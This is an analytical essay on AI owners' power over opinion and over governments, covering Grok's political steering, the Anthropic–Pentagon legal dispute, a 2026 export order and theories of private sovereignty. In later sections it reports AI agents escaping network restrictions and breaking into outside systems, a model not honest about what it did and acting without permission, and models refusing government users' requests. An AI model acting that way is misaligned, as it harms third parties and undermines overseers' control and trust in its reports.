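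Within days Grok was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler. xAI blamed a 7 July update to code that supplied Grok's instructions, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said this code had fed Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours. According to The Decoder, they led Grok to copy the tone of users' posts, even extremist ones, and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. xAI called the episode an accident, but it had deliberately given Grok a very similar instruction about political incorrectness only days before. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed as well.

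The case shows that a few lines of text can change the political slant of a widely used chatbot's answers within hours, and that the head of a leading AI company wanted such a change. It is weaker evidence that owners can steer opinion, because the failures were so crude that users noticed them almost at once, and nobody seems to have measured whether they changed anyone's views.

Even a determined owner may not get the politics it wants from its model, as a later version of Grok suggests. Aldahoul and colleagues put real users' political questions to models from five companies and had three AI judges classify the answers. On the 883 questions that all three judged, they classified 13.4 per cent of Grok's answers as conservative, more than for any other model, but 20.4 per cent as liberal. The judges often disagreed, so these shares are rough. Subtler steering than xAI's would be less likely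 to make the news, so the lack of similar cases elsewhere is only weak evidence that other owners don't steer their models.

### One default for many readers

Because so many people use the same model, it could narrow what they read and write without anyone intending it. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises research on writing with AI help. In one study, the model people used affected how similar their essays became. In another, Indian authors who accepted AI suggestions described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms.

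Small biases might also grow as people influence one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a social network in which 60 per cent of users adopted an AI tool biased on abortion. In the long run, average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the tool's average one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the tool favoured the smaller side. The simulation shows that such growth is possible, but the amount depends on how stubborn the simulated users are.

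The largest test with real readers suggests the opposite. In late 2024, The Washington Post showed some people who searched its website an AI answer above the normal results, citing up to five Post articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared 10,922 readers who got these answers with 26,639 who did not. The AI answers spread readers' attention over a wider range of articles and increased the overlap in what they read. The two groups differed slightly before they searched, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

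This is good evidence that AI search need not narrow what people read. But the system could cite only articles that the newspaper's editors had chosen. A general chatbot selects from many publishers, so its owner's preferences could have more effect. To test the worry about a shared default directly, researchers would need to follow people who rely on one assistant for months and compare what they read with what similar people read without it.

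### Switching, rival models and older media

Users who dislike a model's slant can switch to another model. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read about ChatGPT's supposed bias were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. An owner caught slanting its model may therefore lose users as well as influence. This risk should discourage crude steering, such as that of Grok in May 2025. It does less to discourage a slant that users don't notice, and participants in the autocomplete experiments often didn't notice the slant.

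Rival models give different answers. Aldahoul and colleagues subtracted each model's share of conservative answers from its share of liberal ones, which gave 7.1 points for Grok and 23.5 for a model from the French company Mistral. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance. But all five models in the study leaned liberal on criminal justice reform and economic inequality, so a user who switched between them would still have found a liberal lean on those subjects.

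Newspapers and search engines have long had power of this kind. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes the search engine manipulation effect, in which prominently displayed views shift people's attitudes, often without their awareness and especially if they had no strong opinion beforehand. Search engines now also put AI summaries above their results, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found in experiments that these summaries influence attitudes too. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which the average campaign advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in lower-level American races in 2018. Their steered models had a larger effect, but on support for policy proposals, which may be easier to change than a vote.

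Societies have lived with private influence over opinion before, but AI may still add to it. Everyone who buys a newspaper can read the same editorial, and rival papers can attack it. A chatbot answers each person separately, so critics have no single text to examine, and it can reply to each person's objections. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. If so, a company that controls a popular search engine or social network may have more influence through it than through a better model.

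### What published rules let outsiders check

When a company publishes its model's rules, critics can hold the company to them by testing whether the model follows them and comparing each new version with the last. But publication cannot prove that the live system uses only the published text. According to xAI, Grok was running in July 2025 on instructions that the company thought it had retired. Readers of the published prompt would have had to trust that the surrounding code was working as intended.

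Even a complete and accurate system prompt would not explain everything a model does. Soon after the July incident, Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, which outsiders discovered by testing the model. The Decoder reports that Grok's official prompt did not tell it to do this and instead called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". The programmer Simon Willison thought Grok most likely did it because it had picked up that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later said that Grok had stopped doing this.

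Enough testing can also detect much smaller changes. If a new instruction raised the share of a model's answers that support a policy from 50 to 55 per cent, no individual user would notice. An auditor who collected about 1,600 answers before the change and 1,600 after it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a statistical method for independent audits of this kind.

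The method relies on the underlying model staying the same, so an auditor would struggle to tell a new political instruction from an ordinary update. It also detects only changes, so it would miss a slant present since release. The owner can give its app and its API different instructions, so an audit of one could miss a slant in the other. A hidden loyalty that a model showed only in rare circumstances might never appear in the auditor's sample.

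## How governments and model owners depend on each other

A government that rents a frontier model can test its answers for a hidden slant but cannot read the reasons for them in the weights. Governments rent the models anyway, because private companies have developed the strongest ones. The companies also need governments, both as customers and for permission to build and export. In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from military work and later barred foreigners from using the company's newest models. Both episodes are evidence of how well each side can do without the other.

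### How a rented model becomes hard to give up

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had made using it. Reliance can spread this way without anyone deciding on it. When the Department of Health and Human Services cut off Claude in March 2026, it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not yet know how much of its work relied on the model.

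The cost of switching models lets the owner raise its price or impose conditions. Suppose an agency pays $20 million a year for a model that it expects to use for three more years, and that switching to an equally good rival would cost $15 million in testing, new software and staff time. The agency saves money by switching only if the owner raises the price by more than $5 million a year. It will also accept any restriction that costs it less than $15 million over the three years. If the agency has already tested and approved a second model, so that switching costs only $3 million, the owner can raise the price by no more than $1 million a year.

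A replacement also needs security approval for classified work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before a Pentagon agency cleared it to support classified projects. A rival that starts vetting when a dispute breaks out will probably be cleared too late, so an agency can choose only among companies that already have clearance.

Owners can usually change a model they rent out, because it runs on their own machines. But Judge Lin found it undisputed that once Claude Gov is on military systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Any update must replace the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before approving it. In this arrangement, the owner therefore has influence when it trains the model and again whenever the customer wants a better one.

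Those tests give a model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with what people or earlier models would say. They can reveal that a model often refuses legitimate requests, but they can miss rarer behaviour, as can an audit for political slant. The government called Claude a "black box" for this reason, but conceded in court that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model of that kind.

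### What the owners need from the state

The Pentagon was a small customer for Anthropic. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Spread evenly, the full amount would be $50 million every six months, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But government approval can attract other customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that companies the US government treats as trusted partners gain an advantage over their competitors.

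Government disapproval can drive customers away, and this was the state's main source of power over Anthropic. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, more than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026.

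Owners also need public authorities to approve data centres and grid connections, and they need the US government to permit exports of advanced chips before they can build large data centres in many other countries. A refusal could set a company back further than losing a $200 million contract, since a developer that cannot add computing capacity will struggle to train its next model. The US government can also restrict foreigners' access to the model itself.

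Model owners also depend on legal protection, even against the state. On military systems, Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov nor enforce its usage policy by technical means. The policy was only a contractual promise, so its effect depended on the Pentagon's good faith and the courts' willingness to enforce it.

The US government may soon have a financial interest in AI companies. RUSI notes that Donald Trump and other officials have favoured taking shares in them, after the government took 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in 2025. A government that owned part of Anthropic or OpenAI would have more say in the company but would lose money when it restricted the company's sales.

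### From a $200 million contract to a ban

Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The Pentagon accepted these limits until the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

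Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for his positions on autonomous warfare and surveillance. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. A government can more easily reply that the surveillance question is for legislators to decide, because it concerns whether the law is good enough rather than a maker's judgement about its product.

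The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would gain a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so accepting Anthropic's limits would have broken a general rule.

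An incident that month added to the distrust. According to Michael, in a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

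Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

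Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal designations under two different laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

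Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with the company and one designation on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) left the other designation in force. In its reasoning of 8 April, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

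### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every issue. The law in her case, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at hidden attacks, such as malicious code. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and she saw no basis to suspect it would secretly damage its own model.

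The government's account of the danger had also changed. In a four-page memo written one business day after Hegseth's announcement, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to the models on military systems, the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it.

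She also found procedural faults. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had. The Pentagon's own rules required its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic.

Lin also concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, which violates the First Amendment. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for treating it as a greater risk. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology when they announced the measures. Lin found it telling that the government had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude days before calling the company a danger, and that it later discussed using Anthropic's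 Mythos model in sensitive work.

Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but prevented the government from driving away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

### Judge Katsas's reasoning and the dissent

On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao joined it. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it.

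Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" implied bad intent. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas found that the word doesn't require bad intent, and he considered what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons. He accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState.

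He then had to decide whether the Pentagon had enough evidence of a risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he relied on occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and on the dispute over the overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

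Lin's findings weaken part of this evidence. The only refusals she describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic cannot alter an installed copy of Claude Gov, so an unexpected failure during an operation would have to come from something already in the model that testing had missed, which is possible with any supplier's model.

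The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and it left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh the military risks.

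Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sat on the panel that refused in April to suspend the designation, dissented. Anthropic cites her dissent in its request for a rehearing, which mainly challenges the majority's definition of "otherwise manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took the phrase to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic objects that this definition could cover every government contractor. A truck maker that installs a speed limiter, for instance, controls how its product operates. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated which threats it had in mind.

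The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A soldier whose software won't carry out a lawful order is no better off because the supplier meant well. But this shows only that the Pentagon has a reason to buy from someone else. The designation also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the law allows that only when less drastic measures are not reasonably available. The majority weakened this limit by treating procedural failings as harmless on the ground that a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

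### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different designations under laws with different definitions.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| Outcome | Lin struck the designation down | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

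The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies from Trump's ban and lets contractors use Claude in unrelated business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the surviving designation as binding.

The courts disagreed about retaliation, and the different definitions do not explain why. Lin concluded that the measures were motivated by Anthropic's public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit that they were motivated by the refused contract term. Both findings can remain in force because Lin was judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban as well as a designation. But the same official issued both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so it is hard to believe that he had a different motive for each.

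Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company complained that the Pentagon had designated it without any prior process. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, supported the request. They warned that AI companies would be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their prediction is plausible for companies that want military contracts.

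On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny a rehearing in the Anthropic case, arguing that it raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels, but the odds also depend on how many similar requests it has turned down.

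### The export order of June 2026

In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, but three months later it wanted to restrict who else could use Anthropic's models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

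Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers, including Americans, although the order covered only foreigners. RUSI attributes this to the difficulty of complying any other way. An owner can block connections from abroad fairly easily, but it can't tell from a connection in Chicago whether the user is a US citizen. Business customers would also have had to check their own staff.

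Lutnick's letter referred to technologies essential to national security. According to RUSI, the government and Anthropic also disagreed about a supposed jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A serious jailbreak could have justified withdrawing the model until Anthropic fixed it. But nationality is a poor test for that danger, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

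Access partly returned on 26 June, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Anthropic had little time to contest it in court. When it challenged the Pentagon's designations, it had waited more than two weeks for even a temporary injunction and more than five months for a ruling on the merits. Rivals may match a product like this within months, so a short suspension can do damage that a later court victory doesn't repair.

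The government had also begun to seek influence over models before their release. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order under which companies can voluntarily let the government preview models that meet a classified threshold before any other outside partner sees them. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 first as a limited preview, at the government's request. Companies can formally refuse such requests, but RUSI observes that the order against Anthropic reminded them that the government can compel them to do what it now asks them to do voluntarily.

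The European Union's AI Act also lets officials demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but its powers and procedures are public. Companies and citizens can read the rules and argue about whether officials have followed them, which outsiders cannot do when a threshold is classified.

RUSI also worries that companies negotiate with Washington one at a time. A company that has just been through a dispute, as Anthropic had, will find it hard to refuse the government a preview, and its competitors may agree to one to win favour. A common standard for government access would not remove this pressure, but companies could cite it when officials asked for more.

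### Allied governments and foreign firms

The order showed allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, even if they had done nothing wrong. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries through Project Glasswing. A European power company that had begun using Mythos to repair its software would have had to stop until Anthropic restored access, and neither its contract nor its government could have helped much.

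European leaders met Trump and AI executives including Amodei at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order or reach a firm conclusion. Meanwhile, the White House and Anthropic were working out between themselves how to judge the severity of flaws in AI models. Other governments therefore had little say in a decision that had cut off their companies.

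Foreign customers were more exposed than the Pentagon had been. The Pentagon's copies of Claude ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach, so the company could not have shut them off. Foreign firms that used Fable 5 through the API had no such protection. Governments with enough money and technical staff could ask for installed copies too, though an American company would probably still need the US government's permission to provide them.

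Many countries are trying to reduce this dependence. The European Commission has proposed legislation to expand Europe's computing infrastructure, and a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans what it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. Chile, Singapore and several Gulf states have supported regional or national models. The June order did not prompt all of these efforts, since Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. RUSI argues that restrictions like those in the June order strengthen the case for these projects but doubts that the projects will bring full independence. Their developers would have to overcome the training costs and chip shortages that keep most companies from building frontier models.

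Open-weight models offer governments a cheaper way to avoid this dependence, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a government already holds. Epoch AI estimates that these models are four to six months behind the strongest ones. That gap may matter little for translating documents but a lot for defending against hackers. Many open-weight models come from China. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national programme builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. American restrictions could therefore increase China's influence.

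American companies have their own reason to reassure foreign buyers. According to RUSI, Microsoft promised in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. The promise has some value because Lin's rulings show that a company can win against the US government. But a lawsuit would not keep the services running for a hospital or bank unless a judge suspended the order almost immediately.

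### Could the Pentagon do without Claude?

The Pentagon could hardly have banned Anthropic if it had depended on that company alone. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Claude. Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

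These facts are good evidence that the government could find other suppliers, but weaker evidence that it lost nothing by switching. An agency can block a chatbot in an afternoon but may need months to rebuild the software that relied on it. It is also unclear how far the Pentagon had got with the switch. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But when the government argued to Lin that no injunction was necessary, it said that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

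Hegseth's threat to compel supply and Michael's email of 4 March suggest that officials would have preferred to keep Claude. Their interest in Mythos is stronger evidence, because it came after the break. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Claude was easiest to replace where several companies sold models of similar quality, but Anthropic had few equals that spring in finding software flaws. Parts of the government kept dealing with the company even though the Pentagon had declared it a risk.

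Anthropic also managed without the Pentagon as a customer, and its revenue kept rising steeply after the break. But Lin had suspended the broadest measures in March, so this growth does not show that the company could have survived a lasting ban on selling to any federal agency or military contractor.

The Pentagon still depended on the industry after changing suppliers. By its own account, any other frontier model would be as much of a black box as Claude. Developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so under Katsas's definition OpenAI and Google manipulate their products too. The Pentagon avoided Anthropic's two limits because rival companies would supply it without them. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, it would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force a company to comply. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal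 capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers had a commercial reason to take the business.

Allied governments can also change suppliers, but they gain less from it. A British ministry that moved from Claude to a GPT model would escape Anthropic's terms and prices. It would still rely on an American company that the US government could order to end its access.

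## Whether safety rules set by the owner amount to private sovereignty

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Critics make a broader version of that charge against every company that writes its own safety rules. They argue that a company exercises sovereignty, or final rule-making power over other people, when it decides what a powerful model may do, who may use it and when it is too dangerous to release. Unlike a state, they say, the company is not held to account by elections and courts. The owners answer that they are only being careful with their own products. Both descriptions can fit the same decision, so a fair judgement needs tests whose results could support either one.

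### How ownership becomes power over people

Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an owner's rule over things, from *imperium*, a ruler's power over people. Morris Cohen, an American philosopher of law, argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that this distinction obscures the power over people that ownership gives. The law helps a farmer keep everyone else off his field, though it doesn't give him the strength or seed to work it. A neighbour who needs the field for food must therefore get the farmer's consent, and the farmer can attach conditions. He can demand more if the neighbour's need is greater or other fields are scarcer.

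Cohen was thinking mainly of the great industrial owners of his day, who could in effect tax society's future production and command the services of people who had no other way to make a living. He thought that together these powers came close to what political sovereignty had always been. He concluded that an owner's power, like a government's, needs a justification and that the state may limit it for the common good, but not that private property should end.

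Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), by the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, applies a similar idea to AI. Fortunato argues that dominant firms in earlier industrial eras had great economic influence, but public bodies largely set the rules on competition, labour and finance. Once hospitals, banks and schools rely on a few companies' models, those companies' choices about design, access and price start to work like rules. Cohen's essay suggests that the line between economic influence and public authority was less clear in the past than Fortunato implies, since Cohen saw the owners of the 1920s as rulers of a kind.

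Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, made the workplace her main example in *Private Government* (2017). In her account, government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. It is private when the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Many American employers govern their workers in this sense because they can fire them for what they say or do off duty, although the employers themselves must obey the state. Anderson rejects the reply that workers consent because they can quit. By that reasoning, Mussolini would not have been a dictator as long as Italians could emigrate. She still counts exit as one of four protections for the governed, along with the rule of law, constitutional rights and a voice in decisions.

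Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, explained in *Republicanism* (1997) why good intentions are not enough to make power over others acceptable. A kind master may never hit his slave, but the slave still lives at his mercy and has reason to keep him happy. Pettit calls it domination when someone has the power to interfere with another person at will, even if they never use it. Power stops being dominating when the people it affects can control it, for example by contesting decisions.

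Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turns Pettit's idea into a practical test of whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. He applied this and five other criteria to six arrangements for governing AI, including the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Legitimacy and freedom from domination came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or stop a system. He found strain even in COMPAS, a simple statistical tool that US courts use in sentencing, because defendants cannot inspect it or contest what goes into it. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

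### Five tests

These accounts suggest five signs that a company is governing and not just trading:

- It makes general rules for whole classes of people, where a trader would strike one bargain at a time.
- It has the final say, so no higher authority can reverse what it decides.
- Its decisions affect people who never agreed to them.
- Those people have no practical exit, because they can neither avoid the effects nor find a substitute.
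- They have no outside appeal to anyone independent who could change the result.

A company without the final say is not sovereign in the strict sense. It may still run a private government, as Anderson uses the term, if the people it affects can't leave or appeal. Making general rules is a mark of government, but the rule of law is also one of Anderson's protections, since people are less able to predict what a company will do if it judges every case as it pleases. A one-off decision can therefore lack this mark of government and still dominate someone.

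### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of extra safeguards that the company must introduce as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. In earlier versions, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on safety roadmaps and reports on model risks.

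Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. On Epoch AI's index, the models that held the top position after early 2024 typically kept it for about seven weeks. The new policy would allow a company that is level with its rivals to continue, whatever the state of its safeguards.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that US developers and policymakers also fear letting China take the lead. If Anthropic expected to break its pledge under pressure, withdrawing it openly was more honest than keeping it.

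The rewrite partly meets the test of general rules. The policy is general and public, but it places duties only on Anthropic itself, and other people feel only the consequences. It also partly meets the test of a final say. A government could have required the pause that Anthropic had promised, but none did, so the promise lasted only as long as the company wanted it to. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Hobbes was describing sovereigns, but his argument applies to anyone who makes a promise only to himself. Anthropic's case is more serious than an ordinary personal promise because, as Rost observes, voluntary commitments are the governance that actually operates for the most capable AI systems.

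If the dangers are real, the rewrite clearly affects people who did not consent to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Many experts would put it far lower, but smaller harms have already affected outsiders. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and tests and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, although no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, none of which had been asked whether they would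 accept the risk.

A customer or employee who dislikes the new policy can leave Anthropic, but a company whose network an escaped AI agent might attack has no such choice. The policy change therefore partly meets the exit test for private sovereignty. It fully meets the appeal test, because no outsider could have the change reviewed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce its duty to consider other people's interests.

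In November, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept delays for the sake of safety. But the people whom the delay protects could not have insisted on it, just as those under Pettit's kind master cannot insist on his kindness. Nine months after Anthropic retreated from one of its own voluntary commitments, Amodei now argues that a single company's retreat from such commitments is enough to endanger the public.

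### OpenAI keeps a model back

Ray's (2026) *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October. reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal account, says the model wrote better than its predecessors and could finish more demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of whether a model does what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

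Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that keeps strictly to its permissions may also give up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

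The shelving fails the test of general rules because OpenAI was deciding about one model. Jain said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, but in her reported statements she did not say what result would have met it. The shelving meets the test of a final say more fully than Anthropic's rewrite does, because a government can forbid a release much more easily than it can order one. Even if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, as he threatened to, the government would have obtained Claude for national defence, not for the public.

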